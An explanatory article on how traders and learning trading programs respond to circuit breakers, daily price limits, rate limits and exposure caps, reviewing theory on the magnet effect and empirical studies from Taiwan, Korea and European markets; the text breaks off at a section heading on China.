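# How traders and learning AI agents adapt to pauses, rate limits and exposure caps

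## What are pauses, rate limits and exposure caps, and why can they change the behaviour they govern?

Pauses, rate limits and exposure caps are safeguards, which are rules that stop, slow or cap an activity once a measured quantity reaches a set level, called the trigger. For example, a stock exchange halts trading after a steep fall in prices, an online service refuses requests above a certain number per minute, and a futures exchange limits how many contracts one trader may hold. Similar rules can apply to a computer program that trades, spends money or sends messages without a person approving each step.

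People who know where a trigger is can plan around it, and so can some programs. Financial markets provide a long, well-measured record of how they do this, but understanding it requires a few market terms.

### Orders, liquidity and volatility

Most exchanges match buyers with sellers through an order book, a running list of the prices and quantities at which people have offered to trade. A limit order sets the worst price its sender will accept and stays in the book until someone takes the other side. A market order trades immediately at the best price available. The rules of the Shenzhen Stock Exchange (2023) follow the usual practice of filling orders with better prices first and, among orders at the same price, the earliest first.

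Liquidity is how much a person can buy or sell quickly without moving the price much. Suppose the order book holds offers to sell 100 shares at 10.02 yuan and another 400 at 10.05. A market order to buy 300 shares takes all 100 at 10.02 and 200 at 10.05, which moves the price to 10.05. If 5,000 shares had been on offer at 10.02, the same order would not have moved the price. Market makers, firms that stand ready to both buy and sell, supply much of this liquidity and earn the spread between the best buying and selling prices. *Market impacts of circuit breakers* (Guillaumie, Loiacono and colleagues, 2020), a working paper for the European Union's securities regulator, explains that the spread compensates them for two risks, trading against someone better informed and holding shares that lose value before they can sell them. Sudden price jumps raise both risks, so liquidity tends to shrink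 just when sellers want it most.

Volatility is the size of a price's swings. Guillaumie and colleagues distinguish fundamental volatility, which comes from real news about an asset's value, from transitory volatility, which comes from trades that carry no such news and temporarily push the price away from that value. A pause can help with transitory swings. When the news is real, a pause only delays the adjustment, and trading is likely to be rough when the market reopens. An automatic rule reacts only to the price, which looks much the same in either case.

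### Pauses and price limits

China's exchanges use a daily price limit, which restricts how far a share's price may rise or fall in one day. For ordinary main-board shares in Shenzhen, the limit is 10% either side of the previous close, and the Shanghai Stock Exchange's *Stock Trading Mechanism* gives the same figure for Shanghai. A share that closed at 20 yuan can trade between 18 and 22 the next day, and Shenzhen's system treats an order outside that range as invalid. Trading may continue at the limit itself, but if a share reaches 22 yuan while most holders think it is worth 25, few will sell, and buyers queue at 22 in order of arrival. The next day's range is set around the new close, so a large price change can take several days.

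Sifat and Mohamad (2020) observe in *A survey on the magnet effect of circuit breakers in financial markets* that regulators in emerging markets seem keener on such limits than others, apparently because they want to restrain swings caused by inexperienced investors. The level of a limit is a matter of judgement and can change. In China, shares with a formal risk warning had a tighter limit of 5% until July 2026, when the Shanghai and Shenzhen exchanges doubled it to 10%, as Zhang (2026) reported in *China expands after-hours stock trading under new exchange rules*. The Shanghai Stock Exchange (2026) presented the package of changes as a way to improve pricing and liquidity.

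A trading halt goes further and stops all trading in one security or a whole market. Some halts have no foreseeable trigger, such as when a regulator suspends a share over suspected insider dealing. A circuit breaker has a foreseeable one, because it starts a halt automatically after a large price move. American circuit breakers date from the crash of 19 October 1987, when the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of large companies, fell 22.63%. In the *Brady Report* (1988), the official inquiry into the crash, the largest earlier one-day fall since 1928 was 12.82%, in October 1929.

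The inquiry's commission called for price limits and coordinated trading halts, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Panel Proposes Single Agency to Oversee Wall St* (1988). A later review for the UK government, *Stock market circuit breakers*, sets out the commission's reasons. Rapid falls can feed panic. They also leave limit orders stale, so a morning offer to pay 50 for a share may be filled while the price is falling to 40. When prices swing widely, many would-be buyers stay out because they cannot tell what price an order will get. A pause gives these buyers time to arrive, and an auction at the end of it combines everyone's orders to set a single price.

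The economist Laura Kodres, in *Are Circuit Breakers Doing Their Job?*, writes that supporters of trading pauses did not expect them to change the direction of prices, only perhaps to keep prices from overshooting. She notes that a pause also lets the clearing house, which guarantees futures trades, check whether its members can pay and call for more money from those on the losing side.

By May 1988 a government working group had proposed a one-hour halt in stocks and related products whenever the Dow fell 250 points, according to the same newspaper's *‘Circuit Breaker’ Proposed to Limit Markets’ Volatility*. The exchanges adopted rules that year and amended them in 2012. The measure is now the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, and the official investor guide *Stock Market Circuit Breakers* lists three levels:

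| Fall from the previous day's close | Before 3:25 p.m. | At or after 3:25 p.m. |
|---|---|---|
| 7% (Level 1) | 15-minute halt | No halt |
| 13% (Level 2) | 15-minute halt | No halt |
| 20% (Level 3) | Trading ends for the day | Trading ends for the day |

The markets convert these percentages into index points every day. If the S&P 500 closes at 6,000, everyone knows that the next day's triggers are 5,580, 5,220 and 4,800. Levels 1 and 2 can each halt trading only once a day, so after a Level 1 halt the next trigger is 13%. According to the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), the index crossed the 7% trigger at 9:34:13 on 9 March 2020, a little over four minutes after the opening. Reopening auctions began exactly 15 minutes later, and the index ended the day down 7.6%.

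The United States has a rule for individual stocks, called limit up-limit down, because a single share can collapse while the index hardly moves. The rule keeps each stock within a band around its average price over the preceding five minutes. The band's width is 5%, 10%, 20% or more, depending on the share's price and category, and it doubles for S&P 500 companies in the last 25 minutes of the day. If the price reaches the edge of the band and does not come back within 15 seconds, trading in that stock pauses for five minutes. Because the band follows the recent average, a share can lose a lot in a day without a pause if it falls slowly enough. A Chinese price limit, which is based on the previous day's close, would stop the same fall at 10%.

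European exchanges mostly hold an auction instead of simply halting trading. When an incoming order would trade outside the permitted range, the exchange rejects it or fills only part of it, and continuous trading stops. Some venues freeze the order book for a while before the auction's call phase begins. During the call phase, traders can add, change or cancel orders, and at the end the exchange sets the single price at which the most shares can trade. The call phase lasts for an undisclosed minimum time, then ends at a random moment. If the resulting price would still be outside the range, the auction continues. Guillaumie and colleagues counted 8,896 of these interruptions between April and December 2016 in a sample of 10,000 instruments, and found that only about half of the venues they examined disclosed their thresholds.

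### Rate limits and exposure caps

A rate limit caps how many messages, orders or requests someone may send in a period, or charges for the excess. An early stock-market version was the "sidecar" rule that the New York Stock Exchange added after 1987. According to a Chicago Fed account, once S&P 500 futures had fallen 12 points from the previous close, program trades (baskets of shares that a firm sends as one electronic order) had to wait five minutes. The rule targeted arbitrage, the simultaneous buying and selling that keeps share prices in line with futures prices. The delay made arbitrage riskier and more expensive and let the gap between the two markets widen. Modern rules tend to count messages. Article 48 of MiFID II, the EU's main trading directive, requires exchanges to be able to limit a member's unexecuted orders in proportion to its completed trades, which discourages firms from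 flooding the system with orders they mean to cancel.

An exposure cap limits the position, loss or sum of money one party may have at stake. It is usually meant to keep one trader from dominating a market or running up losses that others would have to cover. The Shanghai Futures Exchange capped silver positions at 3,000 lots, or standard contracts, on 20 January 2026 during a steep rally, according to an AI-generated timeline attached to Caixin Global's *Shanghai Exchange Slaps New Limits on Metal Trading as Prices Soar* (2026). After the 1987 crash, a White House list of options dated 18 March included "aggregate" position limits covering shares and derivatives together (Reagan Library, 1988). A combined cap makes it harder to hold a large position by splitting it between the two markets.

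### Why a known trigger enters the plan

An investor must raise cash by tomorrow, and the S&P 500 is down 6% today. Without a circuit breaker, she could wait until the afternoon and hope for a better price. But if a further fall of one percentage point would halt trading for 15 minutes, she may sell now while she still can. If enough investors do the same, their selling pushes the index to the trigger. This is the magnet effect, the tendency of a price to move faster toward a trigger because the trigger exists. The opposite can also happen, and is called the cooling-off effect. Traders who would lose from a halt may hold back orders that could cause it, so trading calms as the trigger nears.

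Keeping the details of trading halts secret does not solve the problem. Guillaumie and colleagues cite China's market-wide circuit breaker of January 2016, whose fully published thresholds may have helped set off a rush to sell. But they also note that firms may be less willing to supply liquidity when they don't know how long a halt will last. They find no clear evidence on whether disclosure helps or harms stability.

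Economists encountered the general form of this problem in the 1970s, when governments forecast the effect of a new policy by fitting equations to past data and changing the policy figure in them. Robert Lucas objected, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation: A Critique* (1976), that such equations record what people decided under the old policy, and that people decide differently under a new one. He concluded that "any change in policy will systematically alter the structure of econometric models". The Lucas critique also applies to forecasting how often a breaker will trip by counting how often an index fell 7% in the years before the breaker existed.

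Goodhart's law concerns the measured quantity itself. Charles Goodhart, an adviser at the Bank of England, wrote in 1975 that any observed regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". He was writing about British monetary policy and the statistical relations that the authorities had hoped to use to steer it. If an exchange notices that disruptive firms send the most messages and caps messages per account, some of those firms will open more accounts. The count per account then falls while the disruption continues, and the exchange can no longer learn much from the count about who is causing trouble.

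Responses to a known trigger take three broad forms. The first is to act before it, as the investor with the cash problem does when she brings her sale forward. (Holding back belongs here as well.)

Other traders profit from such rules. A trader who expects many others to rush to sell just above the trigger can sell before them and buy back at a lower price. At a price ceiling, where the few shares on sale go to whoever ordered first, a trader with a fast connection can get to the front of the queue.

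People can also get around a safeguard. Kodres writes that attempts to slow or halt one market inevitably send participants to another, which is why the reformers of 1988 wanted stocks and futures to stop together. Traders can also avoid a limit within one market. Shenzhen caps an ordinary order at one million shares, but a buyer who wants three million can send three orders. When activity moves elsewhere, the rule is harder to judge, because the governed market may look calm even though the safeguard has failed.

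### Foresight, trial and error, imitation

All of this assumes a party that adapts, which may be a person or a program. A learning agent is a program that changes its behaviour in response to the results of its past actions. Such a program might start trading by placing orders almost at random, score each one by its profit, and repeat the kinds that scored well more often. It may end up selling ahead of a trigger, as the worried investor does, but the difference in how they come to do so matters.

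A program that can reason from a published rule could sell early on the first day the rule is in force. A program that learns by trial and error must first have met the trigger, or at least its effects on prices. It has little chance to learn from the American market-wide breaker, whose four halts in March 2020 all fell within ten days. Europe's single-stock interruptions occurred nearly a thousand times a month in the 2016 sample, often enough for a program to adapt to thresholds that the exchange had never published. Hiding a trigger therefore hampers a program that reasons from the rule more than one that learns from plenty of practice.

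A program trained to imitate records of human trading can learn to rush trades near a limit without having traded itself, and it can keep doing so after the reason has gone. One trained on Chinese risk-warning shares before July 2026 might still rush to sell at a 4% loss, although the floor has moved from 5% to 10%.

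## Why would a sensible trader sell sooner because a pause might come?

The investor with the cash problem sells early because a halt would take away her chance to sell later. Economists have built several models on this idea, which differ in who sells, why they sell, and how their selling affects everyone else. In these models, the price can reach the level that triggers a halt more often than it would if there were no trigger, even without anyone panicking, when each trader does the best they can given what they believe and what the others are doing.

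### Sellers who must trade today

In *Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility*, Subrahmanyam (1994) considered a market in which some traders have to buy or sell for reasons unrelated to what the shares are worth, as a pension fund does when it owes money to retirees. He showed that when a halt might interrupt their plans, people trade earlier than they otherwise would, which can make prices more variable and price moves larger.

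The harm arises because only so many buyers are present at any one time. Suppose the pension fund must sell six blocks of shares by the close, and each block it sells in one session pushes the price down by 0.1%. If buyers return over lunch, the fund can sell three blocks in the morning and three in the afternoon, and the price falls no more than 0.3% in either session. If it fears that a halt will cancel the afternoon session, it sells all six in the morning and the price falls 0.6%. The company hasn't changed, but the price is now closer to the level that triggers a halt, so the next fund has more reason to sell early.

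This depends on the fund having no choice about the day. A fund that could just as well sell next week would lose little from a 15-minute halt and would have no reason to accept a worse price to avoid one. (Subrahmanyam also worked through a case with two linked markets, in which traders move from the larger to the smaller.)

### Investors who borrow

Investors who have borrowed money have another reason to sell before a halt, even if they have no bills to pay. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) models two groups of investors who disagree about a stock. An earlier draft with the same title (Chen, Petukhov and Wang, 2017) works through the model with numbers.

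The draft's model covers a single trading day. It has one stock, which stands for the whole market, and a safe bond through which investors can lend to each other. The stock makes a single payment at the end of the day. Public news about the size of that payment arrives continuously, and everyone sees it at the same moment. One group of investors forecasts the payment correctly, while the other expects it to grow by two percentage points less over the day. Both groups know they disagree, and neither changes its mind.

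Both groups judge a position by the average logarithm of their end-of-day wealth, a common assumption in finance. This makes losing everything infinitely bad, so neither group will take a position that could wipe it out.

Without a circuit breaker, the price lies between the two groups' valuations, and the richer group pulls it closer to its own:

price = 1 / (optimists' share of wealth / optimists' valuation + pessimists' share of wealth / pessimists' valuation)

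If optimists value the stock at 100 and own 90% of the wealth, while pessimists value it at 98 and own the rest, the price is about 99.80. The stock looks cheap to the optimists, so they borrow to buy more. By the draft's figures, they hold about three dollars of stock for every dollar of their own. The pessimists lend to the optimists and also sell the stock short, which means they sell borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back for less.

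The optimists can carry this much debt only because they can trade at any moment, and so can always cut their position before their wealth runs out. The circuit breaker removes that option. In the draft, the stock closes for the rest of the day if its price falls by a fraction a of the opening price. With a at 5%, a stock that opens at 100 stops trading at 95. During the closure, the news could get bad enough to leave any borrower owing more than the shares are worth, so the optimists repay all their loans at the moment of closure. The pessimists end their short positions then too, because the news might turn out very good.

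Now that nobody is borrowing, the pessimists cannot lend, and the two groups must hold all the shares with their own money. At any price above their own valuation, the pessimists would rather keep part of their wealth in the bond, but nobody is issuing it. So the price has to fall to the pessimists' valuation, where they are content to hold only stock. If trading stopped just after the opening, the price would fall from 99.80 to 98, even though the pessimists own only a tenth of the wealth and nobody has learned anything new.

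The optimists know that the price at the trigger will be the pessimists' price, so each piece of bad news now costs them twice, by lowering the payment and by making a closure more likely. As the trigger nears, they start to sell, and the price has to fall until they no longer want to sell more. The draft's term for this is "self-predatory" trading.

A breaker greatly increases the stock's volatility in the draft's main example, where the news has a volatility of 3% a day. Without a breaker, the stock's volatility peaks at about 3.2%. With one, it reaches 6% at the trigger when a quarter of the day has passed, so news that cuts the expected payment by 1% takes about 2% off the price. The price is also up to 1.2% lower than it would be without the breaker. Three quarters of the way through the day, volatility at the trigger is 4.5% and the price is up to 0.3% lower, because less time remains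 for the pessimists' forecast to matter.

Higher volatility also makes a halt more likely, because a price that swings more widely is more likely to touch any nearby level. Chen and colleagues compared the chance of the price reaching the trigger within 10 or 30 minutes with the chance of it reaching the same level in a market without a breaker. Far from the trigger, the two are about equal. The difference grows as the price falls, then disappears close to the trigger as both chances approach 100%. They call this the magnet effect. The effect also implies that the error described in Lucas's critique is an underestimate. Counts from the years before a breaker will be too low, so a regulator who relies on them may set the trigger too tight.

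In the published article, Chen and colleagues add that trading activity jumps near the trigger and that returns become increasingly skewed to the downside, meaning large sudden falls become more likely than equally large rises. They also report that data on American stock futures support the model.

A halt leaves the pessimists to set the price, so the price falls further in a market where nearly everyone is confident. In the example, a closure takes 1.80 off the price when pessimists hold 10% of the wealth. If they held 90%, the ordinary price would already be about 98.20, and a closure would take off only 0.20.

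The draft finds that days on which the price moves more than 6% between its high and low become rarer, although days with a range of 4.5% to 6% become more common. Having fewer of the largest swings could help investors whose brokers demand cash after a large fall, because fewer of them would have to sell at the bottom.

The theory predicts a magnet effect at the lower trigger but not at the upper one. A closure after a steep rise also ends all borrowing and short selling, so the pessimists set the price there too. This holds the price back on the way up and reduces volatility.

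### How far to trust the borrowing model

The result depends on optimists needing to borrow. In one version of the model, Chen and colleagues include safe bonds that investors can own without anyone having to borrow. If the optimists are rich enough to own the whole stock market without borrowing, they set the price at closure, and the breaker can raise prices and lower volatility. Chen and colleagues argue in their draft that this case is unlikely in practice. They estimate that safe corporate debt in the United States was worth about 17% of the value of shares in 2016, and that the ratio stays below one even with Treasury bonds and similar assets added.

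A second check weakens the result more than the first. The main model allows a loss of any size during a closure, however short, so the optimists repay all their debt. Chen and colleagues also solved a version in which news arrives in 500 small steps, which makes the worst possible loss finite and leaves some borrowing safe. When the optimists started with 30% or 60% of the wealth, the breaker still lowered prices and raised volatility by similar amounts. When they started with 90%, the effects reversed. The 6% volatility figure comes from an example in which the optimists start with 90%, so it is better read as an illustration of the mechanism than as an estimate for any real market.

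A brief halt lowers the price less than a closure for the rest of the day. The draft considers a breaker with two triggers, where the first pauses trading briefly and the second closes the market for the day. Investors still give up borrowing at the first trigger, because they cannot trade for a while. But trading may soon resume, so the stock is worth more to the pessimists than if they had to hold it until the close. America's 15-minute halts are of this brief kind, so a model of a full-day closure overstates their effect.

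The draft and the published article differ on whether circuit breakers leave investors better or worse off. The draft counted halts as a loss because they stop people from sharing risk through trade, but noted that they also protect investors with wrong forecasts, who lose money on average by trading. The article weighs both effects and concludes that a circuit breaker can raise or lower overall welfare, depending on how much of the trading serves to share risk and how much is irrational speculation.

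Lera, Sornette and Ulmann (2024), in *Price dynamics with circuit breakers*, modelled the price directly. In their equations, investors' estimate of the chance of a halt affects the price, and the price's behaviour determines the chance of a halt, so they solved for both together. They too found that volatility rises before the trigger and that the breaker's existence draws the price toward it. Volatility rose less when the halt depended on a set level of volatility instead of a set price. The magnet effect is less likely to be a quirk of one model because two different models produce it, but both leave out the main benefit that supporters claim for a halt, which is time for buyers to find out what is going on.

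### Fear of other sellers

Investors may also sell because they expect others to. This can cause a preemptive run, in which people rush to sell or withdraw because they fear they won't be able to later. Bank runs are the familiar example, and *Liquidity and Financial Market Runs* (Bernardo and Welch, 2004) describes a preemptive run in a stock market.

In Bernardo and Welch's model, investors worry that they may need cash after a run but before prices have recovered. Market makers buy whatever investors sell, but they pay less for each extra share because they dislike holding large amounts of stock. Suppose they pay 100 for the first block and 0.10 less for each one after it. If fifty investors sell a block each in random order, they get about 97.55 on average. Someone who waits and then has to sell gets 95. An investor who thinks she is fairly likely to need the cash may therefore prefer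 to sell with the others. If enough investors reason that way, they cause the run. Bernardo and Welch conclude that fear of a future need for cash is enough to start a run, even if the need never arises.

A run can happen without a halt, but a possible halt gives holders another thing to fear. A small example shows how that fear can spread.

Fifty people each hold the same number of shares. Each can sell now and lose 0.5% of the holding's value, or keep the shares and risk a halt, which would lock them in and cost them 3%. The chance of a halt starts at 10% and rises by one percentage point with each holder who sells, because each sale pushes the price toward the trigger.

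A trader who keeps the shares has an expected loss of 3% times the probability of a halt. Selling is better when that expected loss exceeds 0.5%, which happens when the probability of a halt is above 0.5 / 3, or about 16.7%.

If nobody has sold, the chance is 10%. Holding costs 0.3% on average, which is less than 0.5%, so nobody wants to sell. If the other 49 have all sold, the chance is 59%. Holding would then cost the last person 1.77% on average, so she sells too. Both outcomes are stable because no one can do better by changing course alone. The tipping point is seven sales. After six, the chance is 16% and the rest keep holding, but after seven it is 17% and everyone still holding wants to sell.

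The run leaves all fifty holders worse off. Each loses 0.5% for certain when everyone sells, compared with 0.3% on average when everyone holds, and the chance of a halt rises from 10% to 60%. The facts about the shares are the same in both cases, and only the holders' expectations of each other differ.

The calm outcome can also disappear. Suppose seven of the fifty traders would lose more in a halt, perhaps because they have borrowed money or have a bill due that afternoon. Their losses would be 6%, 5.5%, 5%, 4.5%, 4%, 3.5% and 3.2%, while the other 43 would still lose 3%.

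| Next holder to decide | Loss if locked in | Holders who have already sold | Chance of a halt | Average loss from holding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 6% | 0 | 10% | 0.600% |
| Second | 5.5% | 1 | 11% | 0.605% |
| Third | 5% | 2 | 12% | 0.600% |
| Fourth | 4.5% | 3 | 13% | 0.585% |
| Fifth | 4% | 4 | 14% | 0.560% |
| Sixth | 3.5% | 5 | 15% | 0.525% |
| Seventh | 3.2% | 6 | 16% | 0.512% |
| Each of the other 43 | 3% | 7 | 17% | 0.510% |

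The average loss from holding is above 0.5% in every row. The most exposed holder sells whatever the others do. That sale raises the chance of a halt just enough to make the second most exposed holder sell, and this continues until the ordinary holders sell as well. A run can therefore start even if nobody expects one. The average of the fifty holders' losses, about 3.2%, would give little warning. If all fifty faced a 3.2% loss, holding would cost each of them 0.32% on average and the calm outcome would still be possible.

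The example keeps the cost of selling fixed, which makes a run easier. If each sale made the next one 0.03 percentage points more expensive, the rising cost would offset the rising fear of a pause, and fifty identical holders would never run. At 0.02 points a run could still happen, but it would take 21 sellers to start it instead of seven.

It also treats the holders as fifty separate people. Each sale adds 0.03 percentage points to the average loss of everyone who stays, and the seller ignores this because others bear it. A single owner of all fifty holdings would bear the added loss herself, so she would keep every share. This is one way the cooling-off effect can arise. Investors in the model by Chen and colleagues also ignore their own effect on the price, so the models that produce a magnet effect largely exclude this kind of restraint by assumption.

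### Theories in which a halt helps

In *Transactional Risk, Market Crashes, and the Role of Circuit Breakers*, Greenwald and Stein (1991) focus on buyers who stay out of a crash because they cannot tell what price their orders will get. This uncertainty, which they call transactional risk, was also one of the 1987 commission's reasons for wanting halts.

Suppose a buyer thinks a share is worth 50 and sees it quoted at 46. If she is sure to pay 46, she makes 4 a share. If she might pay anything between 38 and 54, her average gain is still 4, but she could lose 4, so a cautious buyer will order fewer shares or none. When many buyers stay away for this reason, the price has to fall further to attract anyone, for reasons unrelated to the company's value. A pause gives buyers time to learn how much others want to sell and at what price, so they can order with more confidence and the shares go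 to people who are willing to hold them.

This benefit cannot occur in the model by Chen and colleagues. Everyone in it sees the news at once and trades at a known price until the moment of closure, so nobody learns anything from a pause. Chen, Petukhov and Wang (2017) defended these assumptions in a March draft. They objected that a theory which begins with a faulty market and ends by recommending intervention starts "very close to the end point". They also argued that differences in what traders know matter less for a whole stock market, which many people watch, than for a single share.

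The objection is fair as a point of method, since a model of a market with no faults is better for measuring the harm a halt does. But Greenwald and Stein had good reason for their assumption, because prices were uncertain across the whole market in October 1987.

Kodres and O'Brien made a different case for intervention in *The Existence of Pareto-Superior Price Limits* (1994). They argued that when time passes between the decision to trade and the trade itself, a price limit can act as insurance that traders provide to each other. Such a limit is "Pareto-superior" if it leaves some people better off and nobody worse off.

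Suppose a farmer wants to sell wheat futures and a miller wants to buy them, both at around 100, and each must send an order without knowing the price they will get. The price might turn out to be 85, which hurts the farmer, or 115, which hurts the miller. A limit of 10% either way rules out both. The farmer gives up the chance of selling at 115 and in return never has to sell at 85, and the miller makes the opposite exchange. If both dislike risk, both can prefer the limit, even though on some days they cannot trade at all. This example doesn't cover a farmer who sees the price approaching 90 and hurries to sell before it gets there.

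Reviewing the theory in 2020, Kodres judged that in most models any stoppage is harmful compared with unrestricted trading, because it keeps prices from reflecting all the available information. She added that stoppages look better in models with realistic features, such as traders who have different information. The disagreement is therefore largely about which features of a real market to include in the models.

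### Assumptions that decide the matter

One feature that matters is why people are selling. Bongaerts, De Luca and Van Achter (2024), in *Circuit breakers and market runs*, model both a useful and a harmful kind of early selling. In either of the model's two periods, investors may suddenly need cash at the same time. A market maker buys what they sell and lowers the price with each sale, as in Bernardo and Welch.

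If investors need to sell in the first period, selling then is useful and a halt does harm. If they don't, some sell anyway to get ahead of the others in case the need arises later. This precautionary selling is wasteful if the need never comes. An ideal halt would stop only the precautionary selling, but an exchange can't tell the two kinds of selling apart from the orders it receives.

The best trigger then depends on how likely traders are to need cash now or later. If they are likely to need it now, a loose trigger is best because it lets them sell. If the chance of a later need is moderately high, a tight trigger is best because much of the early selling is wasteful. If that chance is small but real, a tight trigger backfires. It limits how much an early seller can lose, so selling early becomes cheap protection against an unlikely event. Bongaerts and colleagues see China's failed market-wide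 breaker as consistent with this last case.

In the example of the fifty holders, suppose a tight trigger cut the cost of selling early from 0.5% to 0.25%. Selling early would then be worthwhile whenever the chance of a halt was above 8.3%. That chance starts at 10%, so all fifty would sell at once, even if none were more exposed than the others.

Traders also have less reason to sell early when the trigger is further away. Suppose the exchange moved it far enough to cut the starting chance of a halt from 10% to 2%. Even the holder who stands to lose 6% would then expect to lose only 0.12% by waiting, and the chain in the table would not begin. A run would still be possible if fifteen people sold for some other reason. Hui Chen, one of the economists behind the borrowing model, made a similar point in an interview for Vereckey's *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*. He said the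 trigger should suit the market's normal volatility, with a wider band for markets that have larger everyday swings.

The loss from being locked in may matter most, and it depends on how long the pause lasts and how much holders have borrowed. In the example with fifty identical holders, a loss of 3% makes a run possible. If the loss were below about 0.85%, the last holder would keep her shares even after the other 49 had sold, so a run could not sustain itself. A short pause in a market with little debt might keep the loss below that level, but a closure for the rest of the day in a market full of borrowers would not.

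The effect of a pause also depends on whether buyers need it. If they already know the price and have the money to buy, a halt only keeps them out, and the models of early selling better describe what happens. If they have stayed away because they cannot tell what price they would pay, the pause brings the benefit Greenwald and Stein describe, but only after trading has stopped, and early selling does its harm before then. A market that recovers when it reopens may therefore still have fallen to the trigger faster because the trigger existed.

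## Do prices and orders speed up near daily price limits?

Daily price limits are a good way to test whether people hurry as these models predict, because shares reach the limits often. In *Statistical Properties and Pre-Hit Dynamics of Price Limit Hits*, Wan, Xie and colleagues (2015) counted the days on which ordinary mainland Chinese shares touched a 10% limit between 2000 and 2011. They found 62,346 cases at the ceiling and 44,216 at the floor.

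In the same data, a share that closed at its ceiling opened higher the next morning 79% of the time, and one that closed at its floor opened lower 86% of the time. Traders had a reason to act early, because those who missed their chance usually faced a worse price the next day, but it is harder to show that they did.

### Momentum that looks like attraction

A share near its daily limit has already moved a long way, and whatever moved it may still be affecting the price. News can take hours to spread, and some traders buy whatever is rising. The tendency of recent price moves to continue is called momentum, and it could take a share from a 9% gain to a 10% gain even without a limit at 10%.

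Studying only days on which the price reached a given level also distorts the results. Suppose there is no price limit, and a fair coin toss moves the price up or down one point every three minutes. A researcher collects every day on which the price got 10 points above its start and lines the days up by the moment it first did so. The last move before that moment is always up. So is the move before it, because a price that had just fallen to 9 would already have reached 10. Earlier moves are more evenly mixed. The price therefore seems to speed up as it nears 10, although the coin is fair throughout.

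A convincing study has to show that prices speed up more near a limit than they would after the same climb without a limit.

### Taiwan

In *The magnet effect of price limits*, Cho, Russell and colleagues (2003) modelled the five-minute returns of 345 stocks on the Taiwan Stock Exchange, which then had a 7% limit, from January 1998 to March 1999. Their model predicts each return partly from the previous three to allow for ordinary momentum, so they could test whether closeness to the limit also helped predict returns.

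The study found that prices clearly tended to accelerate toward the ceiling, with weak evidence of the same at the floor. The result held in data from another period, and simulated trading strategies showed that the effect was large enough to matter economically. However, the study controlled for momentum only over the previous fifteen minutes. If momentum is stronger after a 6% rise than after a 1% rise, some of it could still be mistaken for attraction to the limit.

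*The magnet effect of price limits: a logit approach* (Hsieh, Kim and Yang, 2009) studies individual trades in 439 Taiwanese stocks during 2000. It uses a logit model, which estimates the probability of an event, here a price rise or fall, from several variables at once. The model includes variables that other research had linked to short-term price changes, so that their effects would not be attributed to closeness to the limit. The probability of a further rise increased significantly near the ceiling, and the probability of a further fall increased near the floor.

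Hsieh and colleagues also found that the pull toward the lower price limit depended on how likely it was that people with private information were trading. Some early sellers may have sold because they knew something bad about the company, rather than because they feared being locked in.

### Korea

Du, Liu and Rhee (2005), in *An Anatomy of the Magnet Effect*, used records of both orders and trades for 385 stocks on the Korea Stock Exchange from September 1998 to March 1999. The exchange widened its daily price limit from 12% to 15% during this period. The stocks hit the upper limit 2,668 times and the lower limit 792 times.

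For each hit, they divided the preceding half hour into ten three-minute intervals and compared each with the same stock's behaviour on days without a hit. They measured the difference in standard deviations, a unit based on how much a quantity usually varies. Under the 12% limit, the price rise before a ceiling hit grew from 0.33 standard deviations above normal in the first interval to 3.20 in the last. Trading volume grew from 0.81 standard deviations above normal to 5.31.

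The order records show how traders hurried:

- They placed more new orders on the side that was driving the price, so buy orders piled up before a ceiling hit and sell orders before a floor hit.
- They switched to market orders, which trade at once. Before ceiling hits under the 12% limit, the volume of market buy orders went from 0.39 standard deviations above normal to 3.34.
- In the last few intervals, they also repositioned orders that were already waiting, raising the price on a buy order or lowering it on a sell order.

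On average the acceleration lasted about twenty minutes. Volume was heavier before ceiling hits than before floor hits, but the price moved most sharply in the last three minutes before a floor hit. Du and colleagues suggest that Korean investors were optimistic and expected falls to reverse, so they put off selling until the last moment. Short selling was also expensive, which kept out people who might have bet on a further fall.

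Lining up days by the moment a stock hit its limit can produce the distortion in the coin example, so the comparisons matter more than the rising figures. Du and colleagues first looked at the same stock at the same time of day on the most recent day without a hit, and found no acceleration. That comparison shows only that an ordinary half hour is calm. For a better comparison, they took days after the limit had moved to 15% on which a stock hit the new limit, and looked at the half hour before it passed 12%, the old limit.

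| Kind of rise | Acceleration of price | Acceleration of volume |
|---|---|---|
| To a real ceiling at 12% | 0.062 | 0.102 |
| To a real ceiling at 15% | 0.038 | 0.076 |
| Through 12%, with the ceiling at 15% | 0.021 | 0.041 |

A larger number means the measure rose more steeply as the price approached the level. Prices also sped up on the way to 12% when it was not a limit, as momentum and the choice of days would produce, but they sped up about three times as much when 12% was the actual upper limit.

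The gap between the last two rows may simply reflect stronger momentum in a share up 15% than in one up 12%. To test this, Du and colleagues used NASDAQ, an American exchange with no daily limits. They collected cases from late 1998 in which one of 587 stocks had moved by about 12% or 15%. Prices accelerated before both levels, and the difference was not statistically significant. This supports their case, but they had only a few hundred cases at each level, so they could have missed a modest difference.

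The figures for real ceilings also suggest that a narrower limit pulls prices toward it more strongly, as most of the theory predicts. This evidence is less clean because the exchange also ended Saturday trading and lengthened the morning session by an hour on the day it widened the limit. The market had also risen 66% in the months before the change and rose only 20% in the months after.

### Markets with an alternative

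Several studies of futures found no pull toward price limits. Arak and Cook (1997), as summarised by Sifat and Mohamad, studied US Treasury bond futures between 1980 and 1987 on mornings after a large overnight price change. Overnight news can put the opening price near a limit without any run of trades toward it, which removes much of the momentum problem. If the limit attracted prices, they should have kept moving toward it after the opening. Instead they tended to turn back, and the reversal depended on how close the limit was. Arak and Cook interpreted this as the limit mildly repelling the price.

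Sifat and Mohamad warn against applying such results to shares, because a futures contract usually has a close substitute. Someone who fears being locked into Treasury futures can trade the bonds instead. Berkman and Steenbeek (1998) found no pull in Japanese share-index futures and gave a similar reason, that the contracts traded in both Osaka and Singapore. But a study covering forty-one years of American pork belly and oat futures did report a pull.

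In Spain, a stock that reaches its price limit goes into an auction lasting minutes, so traders face only a short wait. Abad and Pascual (2007) examined intraday trading there from 2001 to 2006 using jointly estimated regressions and found no magnet effect. Clapham (2018) used the same technique on German and Spanish stocks from 2011 to 2015 and also found none.

When the pause is only a short auction, traders lose little by failing to trade before the limit is reached, so these results fit the models in which fear of being shut out drives early trading. The evidence from London is harder to explain this way. Its exchange also interrupts trading for about five minutes, but Brugler and Linton (2014) reported a pull toward the limit among the largest British companies.

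### China

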